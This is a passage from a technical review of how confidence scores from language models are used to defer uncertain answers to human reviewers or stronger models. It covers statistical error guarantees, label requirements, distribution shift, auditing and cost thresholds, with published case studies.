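The researchers rejected the least confident answers step by step and averaged the accuracy of those that remained. This average is essentially 1 minus the AURC, and random rejection would leave it equal to the model's accuracy. The paper gives a weighted F1 score, which is close to accuracy but not identical. On BoolQ, four models show the range:

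| Model | Weighted F1 | Average accuracy, sequence probability | Average accuracy, self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4-Mini | 0.814 | 0.914 | 0.848 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.842 | 0.889 | 0.913 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.840 | 0.840 | 0.841 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.766 | 0.469 | 0.731 |

Self-report did better than sequence probability in over 60% of the 50 model-task combinations, most consistently on the two sets about an author's position. On the science questions and BoolQ, each signal did better about equally often. In roughly a quarter of the combinations, sequence probability fell below the model's F1 score, which suggests that deferring by it would have been worse than deferring at random. Self-report fell below the F1 score in about a fifth. The most extreme case was Gemma 2 on BoolQ, where low-scoring answers were right more often than high-scoring ones, so the system would have sent reviewers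 its better answers and acted on the worse ones.

The correction may have caused some of this. In a yes-or-no task, it adds one constant to every "yes" and another to every "no", so a large difference between the constants could make the ranking depend mostly on which word the model chose. Elahi and colleagues do not report results without the correction, which weakens their trial as evidence against plain sequence probability.

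Fanconi and van der Schaar compared self-report with P(True) in their cascade, using Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They did not test sequence probability. Their measure compares the accuracy gained per unit of computation with the gain from using the larger model for every question. An operator who passed questions on at random would score 0% if checking confidence took no computation.

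When the small model evaluated its own answers, neither signal clearly beat that baseline. When the larger model evaluated them, P(True) improved the return by 118% on easy school science questions and 38% on harder ones, compared with 39% and 3% for self-report. Repeating the self-report five times raised its figures to 50% and 11%, still well below those for a single P(True) query. P(True) takes little compute here because the larger model only processes the question and answer and produces one token.

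Neither signal showed a clear benefit on the two medical tests. For P(True) on MedQA, the paper reports +5.6% in one table and −6.6% in another. The standard error is 9.7 points, so both figures are consistent with no effect.

The same study simulated a human expert who gave the reference answer, and it counted each deferral to the expert as a tenth of an error. The cascade had a lower total penalty than either model alone on three of the four tests, all except MedQA. Real experts sometimes disagree with the reference answer, and deferring to a busy one may warrant a penalty far larger than a tenth of an error.

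### When another model receives the case

A trial that defers to another model tests both whether the score identifies the errors and whether the second model can correct them.

*System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) tested deferral in the video game Doom. Fast decision models, which assign a probability to every option in one pass and write no text, chose commands such as attacking an enemy or opening a door. The test set had 600 command questions from 42 games, and an answer counted as right if it matched a rule-based program's. The score was the probability of the chosen option, the closest equivalent of a decision-token probability. The 30% of decisions with the lowest scores went to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a reasoning model that got 69% right when it answered all 600 questions.

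| Decision model | AUROC | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with 30% deferred | Gain over random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.67 | +0.05 |
| Kev 9B | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.62 | −0.01 |
| Strands Decider 2B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.60 | −0.02 |
| doomGemma, trained on the game | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.84 | +0.03 |

For the base version of Laya, every 100 deferrals produced a net gain of about 63 correct answers, compared with 13 for random deferral. For Kev and Strands, confidence was no better than chance at choosing what to defer. Both models were among the most accurate of those not trained on the game, so anyone who picked a model for its accuracy would have ended up with a confidence score that was useless for deferral.

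Shuffling the order of the options halved Laya's gain, to +0.07. Laya's confidence distinguished the kinds of situation it handled well from those it handled badly, but hardly separated right from wrong answers within one kind (AUROC 0.52). It was right in 98% of the situations that called for fighting and in none that called for leaving through the exit, so a game with a different mix of situations could give a very different result. The reasoning model wrote a median of 1,300 tokens per decision, far too many for a game that needs two decisions a second.

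doomGemma's confidence also ranked its errors well, yet deferral made the combined system slightly less accurate because the reasoning model was worse at the game than doomGemma was. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* has the same handicap: its second model was right on only 87.5% of the prompts, compared with 92.7% for the model that deferred to it.

In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026), a cheap commercial decision model, Jev, judged whether documents supported 495 human-labelled claims. Jev's less confident verdicts went to GPT-6 Astra, whose interface returns no token probabilities. Passing on the same share of claims at random did just as well. Astra's own errors also explain this result, which might otherwise count against confidence scores.

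Jev's confidence partly distinguished its errors from its correct judgments (AUROC 0.72). But Astra was right on only 34 of the 100 claims that Jev got wrong, so deferring to Astra could have corrected at most 34 errors, even if the score had identified all 100. Astra was also wrong on 41 of the 395 claims that Jev judged correctly. Deferring on the same score would have helped much more with a reviewer who could correct most of the 100 errors, so the trial can't settle whether the score would be useful for deferring to a person.

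### Errors among the most confident answers

Few of these trials report the error rate among the most confident answers, on which high-stakes use depends. The trial by do Rosario and Atef does. When the confidence threshold was high enough that Jev judged only 35% of the claims, 2.9% of the claims it approved were unsupported, down from 15.9% with no threshold. Alkiek and colleagues give a figure for likelihood on BBH only at 90% coverage. Elahi and colleagues publish curves averaged over pairs of models, which can hide a case as bad as Gemma 2 on BoolQ.

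The samples are also small for this purpose. With 150 test questions, the most confident fifth is 30 answers, and even if none of them is wrong, the true error rate could still be almost 10%. Formal limits on the error rate are calculated from the same kind of count, so they need larger samples too.

### What a free score is worth

Sequence likelihood takes almost no extra compute, and using it to defer a tenth of the BBH cases caught a third of the errors. Its AUROC was above 0.6 in 10 of the 12 combinations that Phillips and colleagues tested. It is usually better than choosing answers to check at random, and a team can detect a failure as complete as Gemma's by marking a few hundred answers.

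Likelihood's low cost matters less when human review is the main expense. Suppose one review costs as much as generating 500 answers. Sampling ten more answers to each of 1,000 questions then costs as much as 20 reviews. If 20 extra reviews found errors about 37% of the time, as likelihood's did on BBH, they would catch about seven. Semantic entropy would therefore be worth its cost if it caught more than seven additional errors per 1,000 questions, which is plausible for models like Llama or Qwen on trivia.

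A platform that handles a million posts a day and can review 200 would spend a hundred times its review budget on the same ten samples per post. Its remaining options are likelihood and a trained probe. The probe adds almost nothing to the running cost, but building one requires marked answers and access to the model's internal state.

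## What a statistically guaranteed threshold does and does not promise

A team with enough labelled cases can control its error rate without a calibrated score. It counts the wrong answers that score above a candidate threshold, allows for chance, and keeps the threshold only if the error rate among accepted answers is very probably within a target, such as 10%. This is the strongest reply to the calibration failures described so far, because the method uses the score only to sort cases. A crude score lowers coverage but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

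Zellinger and Thomson (2024), in *Efficiently Deploying LLMs with Controlled Risk*, calibrated token probabilities with only 50 to 100 labelled examples. This calibration provides no statistical guarantee. To add one, they recommend an algorithm from Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017). Several recent methods for language models work similarly.

### Choosing the threshold

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, call their version CIC. It has five steps:

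1. Set aside labelled cases that resemble the ones the system will handle.
2. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the labels.
3. For each candidate, count the accepted answers and the wrong ones among them.
4. Compute an upper confidence limit on the true accepted-error rate.
5. Among the candidates whose limit is within the target, choose the one that accepts the most cases. If there are none, defer everything.

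Suppose a moderation team labels 500 posts and wants an accepted-error rate of at most 10%, with 95% confidence. It tries five thresholds (the counts are invented):

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 1% | 6% |
| 0.95 | 200 | 6 | 3% | 7% |
| 0.90 | 300 | 15 | 5% | 9% |
| 0.80 | 400 | 29 | 7.25% | 11% |
| 0 (accept all) | 500 | 60 | 12% | 16% |

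The team chooses a threshold of 0.90, which gives 60% coverage. At 0.80 the observed error rate is also below 10%, but the upper limit on the error rate is not, so the low observed rate could be luck.

These limits come from the Clopper–Pearson method. For k wrong answers among n accepted ones, the limit is the error rate p that solves:

P(at most k errors in n cases, each wrong with probability p) = γ

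Here γ is 0.01, the 5% allowance for a mistake divided by the five candidates. Dong and Shinnou also test a simpler formula, the Hoeffding bound, k/n + √(ln(1/γ) / 2n). It is looser, giving 13.8% instead of 9% for 15 errors in 300 cases, so the team would have to reject the threshold of 0.90.

For a threshold fixed in advance, the accepted labelled cases are a random sample of all the cases it would accept, so the number of errors follows a binomial distribution. The limit is too low only if the sample contains unusually few errors, which has a probability of at most γ. With five candidates and γ = 1%, the chance that any of the five limits is too low is at most 5 × 1% = 5%. The team can therefore pick any candidate and still have at least 95% confidence that its limit is not too low.

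Dividing the allowance like this, called a Bonferroni correction, reduces coverage. Fixed-sequence testing avoids the division by testing the candidates from strictest to loosest, each with the full 5%, and stopping at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can be chosen only if the strictest unsafe one passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. In the example, the limit at 0.80 falls to 9.8%, so the team can accept 400 posts instead of 300. The sequence has to start with a threshold that accepts a reasonable number of cases, because one that accepts only a handful can't pass even with no errors.

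Published experiments don't always follow the proofs. Dong and Shinnou divide the allowance among thresholds in their proof, but in their experiments they give every threshold the full amount and cite fixed-sequence testing. Their algorithm doesn't stop at the first failure, as that method requires, so neither argument fully justifies it. Wang, Duan and colleagues also don't divide the allowance in *COIN*, a similar method presented at AAAI in 2026. They rely on the accepted-error rate rising as the threshold loosens, which is only approximately true.

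### Targets, coverage and observed errors

Wang and colleagues tested *COIN* with five language models on CommonsenseQA and TriviaQA, randomly splitting the questions into labelled and test halves 100 times. On CommonsenseQA, the score was the entropy of the model's probabilities for the answer options, so it required only token probabilities. With a target error rate of 15%, an average of 14.2% of Qwen2.5-14B's accepted answers were wrong on CommonsenseQA and 12.6% on TriviaQA. The target was modest for CommonsenseQA, where the model was wrong on only about 16.5% of questions without deferral.

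Dong and Shinnou used the same two datasets, with semantic entropy from ten samples as the score, and included stricter targets. These are some of their CommonsenseQA results with the Clopper–Pearson limit, averaged over the splits in which the method found a threshold:

| Model | Error rate without deferral | Splits with no threshold, 5% target | Coverage, 5% target | Accepted-error rate, 5% target | Coverage, 10% target | Accepted-error rate, 10% target |
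|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 0 of 100 | 66.1% | 4.4% | 86.5% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 0 of 100 | 39.1% | 4.1% | 60.8% | 9.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 86 of 100 | 4.1% | 5.5% | 13.2% | 7.1% |

Vicuna's 5.5% is above the 5% target, but this alone doesn't contradict the guarantee. The 95% confidence applies to the whole procedure, including the splits in which it finds no threshold. If a score can't meet the target at any threshold, every threshold that passes is a mistake, and the guarantee only makes such mistakes rare. An operator who tries many scores or models until one passes is more likely to accept one by mistake.

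Average error rates are also a weak check on a guarantee that limits how often the error rate exceeds the target. Wang and colleagues measured the share of correct answers that the system kept, counting it as 0 in any split where the test error rate exceeded the target. For Vicuna-13B with a 25% target, this share averaged 0.79 with the Clopper–Pearson limit and 0.92 with the looser Hoeffding bound. The Clopper–Pearson limit always accepts at least as many answers, so its lower average must come from the roughly one in seven splits that missed the target. Some of these misses are due to chance variation in the test half and don't break the guarantee, which applies to the true error rate rather than the rate in one sample.

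A smaller labelled set makes the guarantee harder to obtain. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, used 200 labelled questions per dataset and did apply the correction for multiple thresholds. The score was verbalised confidence, though the procedure would accept any other. Shen tested 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on the science questions of ARC-Challenge and on TruthfulQA. With a 20% target, only 3 of the 22 combinations received a threshold:

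| Model and dataset | Coverage | Accepted-error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC-Challenge | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

With a 10% target, none did, even though Qwen2.5-14B was wrong on 8.2% of all ARC test questions. A single preset threshold that accepts all 200 labelled cases passes a 10% target only if there are at most 12 errors (6%). With 20 candidate thresholds and the Bonferroni correction, the maximum is 8 errors (4%).

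A team can keep more answers by accepting a weaker guarantee. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, use a rule whose guarantee holds only as the number of labelled cases grows without limit. With a target error rate of 15%, the rule kept 46.2% of answers to questions about conversations and 58.7% of answers to medical entrance questions from MedMCQA, about 6 and 7 percentage points more than with a Hoeffding bound. Average error rates stayed within the target.

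### Labelled cases needed for high stakes

The smallest useful sample contains no errors. If the true accepted-error rate were α, the chance of seeing no errors in n accepted cases would be (1 − α)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this has to be at most 0.05:

| Target | Accepted cases, no errors | Accepted cases, one error | Accepted cases, no errors, 20 candidate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 57 |
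| 1% | 299 | 473 | 597 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 5,989 |

The first two columns of case counts assume a single threshold fixed in advance, and the last uses the Bonferroni correction. All the counts refer to accepted cases, so at 40% coverage a team needs about 7,500 labelled cases to get 2,995 accepted ones, and about 15,000 to get 5,989.

Even these figures are optimistic, because a good system usually makes some errors. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the 1% target, it has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 299 cases. With 2,000 accepted cases, the threshold can pass with up to 12 errors, and the same system has about a 79% chance of staying within that limit.

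The labels also have to be more accurate than the target. If labellers wrongly mark 1 in 200 correct answers as errors, a sample of 2,995 will contain about 15 apparent errors even if the system made none, so a 0.1% target is out of reach. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) flipped 10% of the labels at random in a test with a 10% target, and coverage fell from 84.9% to 8.5%. Random mistakes make the threshold too cautious, but labellers who share the model's misconceptions would make it too lenient.

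### How a weak score pays for the guarantee

Some deferral is unavoidable when the model's overall error rate exceeds the target. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the minimum. Let μ be the overall error rate, α the target and d the share of cases deferred. The accepted cases can contribute at most α(1 − d) errors and the deferred cases at most d, so μ ≤ α(1 − d) + d. Rearranging gives:

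d ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

A model that is wrong on 30% of cases must defer at least 22% of all cases to meet a target of 10% errors among those it answers. That minimum assumes its confidence score ranks every error below every right answer, and a weaker ranking requires more deferral.

A model may defer many more questions than it needs to in order to meet an error target. Salem and colleagues tested this on ARC-Challenge with a target of 10% errors among accepted answers, measuring confidence by the probability of the chosen option, which is a decision-token probability. Qwen3-4B was wrong on 12.6% of questions, so it had to defer at least 3%, and it deferred 15%. Gemma-3-4B was wrong on 22.3%, so it had to defer at least 14%, and it deferred 71%. Gemma's accepted answers were accurate, but people would have had to answer most of the questions.

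Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with targets of up to 20%. The most permissive of three methods found an acceptable threshold in only 80 of them. The guarantee held up well, as that method's thresholds exceeded their target in only one of 409 cases over five random splits. Most failures to find a threshold came from high error rates and weak scores. The two scores based on token probabilities had average AUROCs between about 0.49 and 0.62 on seven of the eight datasets, and about 0.8 on the eighth, which involved extracting data into a fixed format.

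### Subgroups and the severity of errors

The guarantee applies to the average over all accepted cases, so the error rate within one group can be much higher. Suppose a system accepts 950 posts in English, 10 of them wrongly, and 50 in another language, 15 of them wrongly. The error rate among accepted posts is 2.5% overall but 30% in the second language. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) reports a similar variation in software that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The software agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories.

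An operator can set a separate threshold for each group, but this requires more labels, reduces coverage and protects only the groups the operator has defined. Certifying a 1% target in ten groups at once, with one preset threshold each, takes at least 528 error-free accepted cases per group. Salem and colleagues set thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions as well as for the whole set. For Qwen3-4B, the accepted-error rate then stayed within 10% in all 500 random splits, compared with 89% of splits for a single threshold, but coverage fell from 84.9% to 47.8%.

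A harmless mislabelling and a fatal drug dose also each count as one error. A 1% accepted-error rate on 10,000 cases allows 100 errors of any severity, whereas the cost-optimal threshold takes into account how much harm an error does. An operator can instead give each error a severity between 0 and 1 and bound the average severity, because the Hoeffding bound applies to any values in that range. But if one rare type of error is a thousand times worse than the rest, the average depends on errors that may not appear in a sample of a few hundred cases.

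### When future cases differ from the labelled ones

The proof requires new cases to come from the same source as the labelled ones. Salem and colleagues tested a mild departure from this by setting a threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then changing the mix to 17% easy, 33% medium and 50% hard. The accepted-error rate exceeded its 10% target in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama-3.1-8B. They defined difficulty by the model's own score, which could have exaggerated the effect. When they used another model's score, the figures were 31% and 36%. Changing the prompt can have a larger effect. Asking for reasoning raised Qwen's accepted-error rate from 7.3% to 20.3% at the same threshold.

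Moving a threshold to a different task is even riskier. Shen applied thresholds from ARC-Challenge to TruthfulQA with five models, and all five exceeded the 20% target, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Kotte moved thresholds between datasets in 16 tests with a 10% target, and 14 failed. The new datasets had overall error rates of at least 40%, so any threshold that met the target would have had to defer at least a third of the cases.

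The choice of score affects how well a threshold holds up under such changes. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested models that assign probabilities to a list of options. Thresholds were set using a mixture of familiar tasks and two unfamiliar ones, then tested under nine further shifts, such as new subjects and reordered options. With three versions of each model, this gave 27 tests per model. For Qwen3-0.6B, with a 10% target, thresholds on the highest option probability failed in 15 tests, and the accepted-error rate averaged 16.0%. Thresholds on a learned score that also used the number of options and the gap between the top two probabilities failed in 5. For the larger Qwen3-4B, thresholds on the highest probability failed in 5 tests and those on the learned score in 3.

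The two scores ranked errors almost equally well within each task, so the difference probably came from comparing tasks with different numbers of options. With either score, even the small model's most confident 5% of decisions were wrong at least 30% of the time on a set of banking requests with 77 possible labels.

Thresholds sometimes transfer to new data. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on one collection of long factual texts and tested them on another. Error rates were somewhat higher on the second collection but stayed close to the targets. The two collections pose similar tasks, which may explain the better result.

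### Auditing a random sample of accepted cases

An operator can't detect these failures from the deferred cases alone, because the errors that matter are among the accepted cases, which nobody reviewed. To detect them, the operator can also send people a random sample of accepted cases. Suppose a system accepts 10,000 cases a week and reviewers check 300 of them, chosen at random. If they find 3 errors, the upper limit on that week's accepted-error rate is 2.6%, with 95% confidence. This limit depends on random sampling from all accepted cases, so checking only those just above the threshold, or those that users complain about, gives no such limit for the rest.

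Repeated checks create a problem similar to the multiple-threshold problem. A weekly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the weeks are independent. "Anytime-valid" statistical methods keep the total chance of a false alarm below a set level however often the operator checks.

Language models can reduce the number of human labels an audit needs. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines labels from model judges with human labels on a randomly chosen 5% to 15% of cases. The guarantee held even when the judges were biased or made the same mistakes as each other, because it depends on the random human checks. Poor judges only increase the number of checks needed.

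Audits still take time to reveal a problem. In a simulation from *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), a question-answering model began to receive harder prompts at step 200. Its true error rate passed the allowed level at step 280, but the alarm came only at about step 500. An operator has to decide in advance how many errors it can tolerate during such a delay, and audit more heavily if it can tolerate very few.

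Kotte shows that feedback on accepted cases alone can't guarantee control under every possible shift, because the system has to accept new kinds of cases before it can learn whether it handles them well. A monitor that also received the correct answers to deferred cases, and deferred whenever it lacked enough evidence to accept, met the target in all 16 dataset transfers. Reviewers already answer the deferred cases, so deferring to people supplies part of this feedback. The operator only has to record what the model would have answered and compare it with the reviewer's answer. If the model starts doing well on a kind of case it used to get wrong, this record can justify a lower threshold, provided the team first tests the new threshold on fresh labelled cases.

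## Working systems and the people who receive the deferred cases

A confidence threshold can meet its error target and still waste reviewers' time, or send cases to people who handle them no better than the model. Organisations publish little about how deferral works in daily use. Most of the evidence comes from tests on stored data, where no person received a deferred case.

### A second model as the gate for content moderation

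The most detailed of these tests comes from the company Zefr and two Israeli universities. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, used a second model to decide which moderation decisions people should review. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The language model answers a moderation question with one digit: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 if the evidence is inconclusive and 3 if the policy doesn't clearly cover the case. It also states its confidence from 0 to 100.
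2. Software records the highest token probability, the gap between the top two, and how widely the probability spreads over the top five tokens.
3. The second model, a simple linear formula fitted to graded answers, combines these numbers with the stated confidence and any reason for uncertainty. Its output is the estimated chance that the answer is right.
4. If that estimate is below a threshold, the case goes to a person.

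The reasons for uncertainty also help decide who should handle a case. If evidence is missing, the case should go to a senior reviewer, but if the policy has a gap, someone needs to rewrite the guidelines.

Bachar and colleagues compared the second model with using only the highest token probability from step 2. They tested both on the 1,680 English texts in OpenAI's moderation dataset and on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. On the texts, the second model had a higher AUROC for all seven language models tested. AUROC rose from 0.836 to 0.935 for GPT-4o-mini but only from 0.903 to 0.906 for GPT-4o. On the videos, AUROC rose for four language models and fell for five, dropping from 0.752 to 0.683 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

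Token probabilities were still the most useful input on the texts, since for most language models, removing them from the second model raised costs more than removing any other input. Written-out reasoning inflated confidence and harmed calibration, as in the training experiments, so all reported results come from models that answered directly.

### Whether the reviews paid for themselves

Bachar and colleagues estimated that a review cost about 64% as much as an error. They based the cost of an error on revenue lost when dissatisfied customers leave, so it excludes harm to the people who see or post the content. For GPT-4o-mini on the texts, they reported a cost of $127 with no review, $138 with token probability alone and $38 with the second model.

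These figures overstate the benefit of review. The cost formula subtracts the cost of each error that a reviewer catches, but the $127 already includes the cost of those errors, so the comparison counts each caught error twice. If an error costs $1 and a review costs $0.64, catching the error saves $0.36. The formula instead gives a cost of −$0.36, which looks like a saving of $1.36 next to the $1 cost of no review.

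The published results allow a corrected estimate. The test set had 135 errors in about 900 cases, and the reported F1 scores, which combine two kinds of accuracy, imply roughly how many errors each method caught. The last two columns give the total cost, measured in reviews:

| Policy for GPT-4o-mini | Cases reviewed | Errors caught | Cost at the 64% ratio | Cost if an error equals 5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
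| No review | 0 | 0 | 211 | 675 |
| Token probability alone | 339 | about 115 | 370 | 438 |
| Second model | 148 | about 100 | 203 | 324 |
| Review everything | about 900 | 135 | 900 | 900 |

At the company's cost ratio, using the second model saves about 4%, while using token probability alone costs much more than having no review. By the same calculation, using the second model saves nothing on the texts for the other six language models.

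A better score would not solve this problem. When a review costs 64% as much as an error, it saves money only if the answer has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. In a yes-or-no decision, software could reverse such an answer, which would leave less than a 36% chance of error without the cost of a review. Human review of yes-or-no decisions therefore makes sense only if it costs less than half as much as an error. When an error costs as much as five reviews, both methods save money, and the second model saves more.

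### Support replies, invoices and bookkeeping

ZenML's *Using Token Log-Probabilities to Detect and Filter LLM Hallucinations in Customer Support* (2024) describes a test at Gusto, which sells payroll and personnel software. Gusto calculated a sequence-level confidence score, the average log probability per token, for 1,000 generated answers to customers' questions, and support experts marked each answer as good or bad. In the most confident group, 76% of answers were good, compared with 45% in the least confident. Low-scoring answers tended to be vague and were more likely to contain invented details. ZenML gives no results from using the score to route live questions.

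The gap between the most and least confident answers is useful only if an error costs between about 1.8 and 4.2 times as much as a review. Below that range, even the least confident answers aren't worth reviewing. Above it, even the most confident ones are, because 24% of them are wrong. Gusto also found that changing the prompt shifted the scores, so the threshold would need resetting whenever the prompt changed.

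Spotify had the opposite result when it built software to read invoices for its finance department. *Building Confidence* (2024) plots the length-normalised likelihood of extracted values against their accuracy and shows no clear correlation for the invoice total, the invoice number or other fields. One possible reason is that a model can copy a wrong number, such as a subtotal, as confidently as the right one, since both are printed clearly on the page.

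Agreement among five different models did correlate strongly with accuracy, and Spotify adopted it. The method requires several model runs per invoice, and the resulting score is coarse. With seven models, a single disagreement lowers confidence from 100% to 86%, so a 90% threshold requires all seven to agree. In one example, engineers asked each of seven models in five different ways, and 33 of the 35 answers agreed, for a confidence of 94%. Exact matching worked badly on long fields such as addresses, so the engineers split them into parts such as street and city.

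The clearest account of a live system is *Productizing Uncertainty* (2026), in which the finance company Float describes software that uses a language model to assign business transactions to accounting categories. Every customer has a different list of categories, so Float trains a separate small model on each customer's past transactions. This model estimates how likely the language model's choice is to be right, and bookkeepers receive the doubtful cases. Float doesn't rely on raw token probabilities to decide which cases to defer because it considers them, like the language model's stated confidence, too poorly calibrated.

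For a new customer, Float's system automates only the most obvious transactions, then automates more as bookkeepers' decisions accumulate. Float sets the threshold so that at least 90% of automated entries should be right. It does not publish the accuracy it has achieved or the share of transactions it automates.

### Simulated sales quotes

Token probabilities did better in a sales assistant that has so far run only in simulation. In *LoMASA*, Liu and Du (2026) built 500 negotiations from public supply-chain data, with 1,512 decisions about whether to commit to a quote and whether to involve a manager. Ordinary code calculated every price and sent any quote that broke a pricing rule to a manager. For the rest, a local model chose among single-token options. If neither this model nor a second, slower one was confident enough, the case went to the salesperson.

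The rules sent 42.5% of decisions to a manager, the assistant settled 38.0% alone, and 19.5% went to the salesperson. For the decision to commit, the option probabilities had an expected calibration error of 0.016, compared with 0.125 for the same model's stated confidence. They also ranked errors better, with an area under the risk-coverage curve of 0.092 against 0.152.

The assistant was wrong about whether to commit in 10.6% of the decisions it made alone, slightly above the 10% target. Liu and Du had set the thresholds using the observed error rate on earlier cases, without the allowance for chance that a statistical guarantee requires. The pricing rules alone would have been equally accurate on these decisions, but the assistant was more cautious. Only 15 of its commitments later fell below the minimum profit margin, compared with 26 under the rules.

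Because of this caution, managers received 90 unnecessary cases. The assistant still missed 15 of the 49 risky quotes that no rule covered. It sent 11 of the others to a manager and 23 to the salesperson.

Adding eight similar past cases with their outcomes to the prompt raised the AUROC for spotting quotes that needed a manager from 0.631 to 0.782. The slower model settled only 1.5% of the decisions about whether to commit, so it mostly delayed the handover to a person. Liu and Du did not measure how long people spent on any case, so the hours saved are unknown.

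### Letting the model choose

An operator who can't see token probabilities might ask the model which answers to check. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection*, dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025) tested two ways of doing this with four models on stored tweets from 16 disasters. In the first, the model stated a probability that each of its labels was right, and software selected the 20% with the lowest probabilities for a disaster manager to check. This beat random selection in all but one combination of model and disaster.

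In the second, the model saw a list of labelled tweets and picked the ones to check. It often returned the wrong number of tweets, and its choices changed with the order of the list. Although the calculations assumed that people corrected every mistake they saw, almost no model's labels reached 100% accuracy until people had checked every tweet, so some mistakes were among the most confident labels.

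A model can also decide case by case whether to act or escalate to a human. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this on recorded human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and films. Each model predicted the person's decision, then used the stated accuracy of a simple prediction rule to choose whether to act or escalate.

Even models from one developer differed widely in the accuracy at which they escalated half the time. That accuracy was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, and 56% and 81% for two sizes of Qwen3.5. Replacing one model with another from the same family could therefore greatly change how many cases people receive.

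Stating the costs in the prompt helped some models. When the prompt said that an error cost four times as much as an escalation, GPT-5-mini's share of cost-optimal decisions rose from 64.7% to 75.8%, and it reached 87.1% with more reasoning. The same statement barely helped Qwen3.5-9B.

Fine-tuning had the largest effect. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to read its accuracy from the prompt, calculate the expected cost of an error and compare it with the cost of escalating. The model then made the optimal decision in almost every test, including on films, which were not in the training data. But the training did not teach it to judge its own accuracy. When the prompt left the accuracy out, the model produced its own figure, usually between 75% and 85%. Its share of optimal decisions fell to about 84% overall, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as an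 escalation.

Other models asked for help even when doing so could only lower their score. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) charged models points for consulting an expert. At the highest charge, a correct expert answer scored less than the model's own wrong answer, yet seven open models still asked for help on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. When help was free, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased the request rate by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6.

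In a separate test on 2,000 trivia questions, You and colleagues used software to choose between the model's answer and the expert's by comparing the model's calibrated stated confidence with the expert's accuracy minus the penalty for asking. This earned 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than the eight models' own choices. But using each model's average accuracy instead of its confidence in each question worked just as well. The gain therefore came from applying the penalties consistently, not from identifying the questions the model was likely to get wrong.

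Models use something like confidence when they decline to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), the researchers altered the internal state of Gemma 3 27B to raise or lower its confidence. The model declined as few as 7.0% of questions when they raised its confidence, and as many as 66.5% when they lowered it.

GPT-4o's choices, however, wasted much of the information in its token probabilities. When GPT-4o had to answer all 1,000 multiple-choice questions, it got 63.7% right. When it could decline, it answered 434 and got 69.1% of those right. Its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90. If that holds for these questions, a threshold that accepted the 434 most confident of its original answers would have been right on at least 81% of them:

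- Suppose w of the 434 accepted answers are wrong. Then 434 − w are right, and 637 − (434 − w) = 203 + w right answers fall below the threshold.
- Each accepted wrong answer outranks all of those, which makes w × (203 + w) wrongly ordered pairs.
- With 637 right and 363 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.90 allows about 23,100 such pairs, so w can be at most 81.

The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although they all had one, and this may explain part of the difference. Still, these experiments support leaving the decision to software outside the model. An external rule applies the same costs every time, and the operator can test it on past cases.

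### When the reviewer is wrong

The cost threshold derived earlier assumed a reviewer who makes no mistakes. Suppose a review costs r, an error costs e, and the reviewer is wrong on a share h of the deferred cases. The expected cost of deferring is then r + h × e, and acting on an answer with probability p of being right is cheaper when:

p > 1 − r/e − h

A reviewer who errs 5% of the time lowers every threshold by 0.05:

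| Cost of an error, in reviews | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer wrong on 5% | Reviewer wrong on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

The confidence threshold for deferring to a reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time never goes above 0.95, however serious an error is, because above that point the model is more likely to be right than the reviewer.

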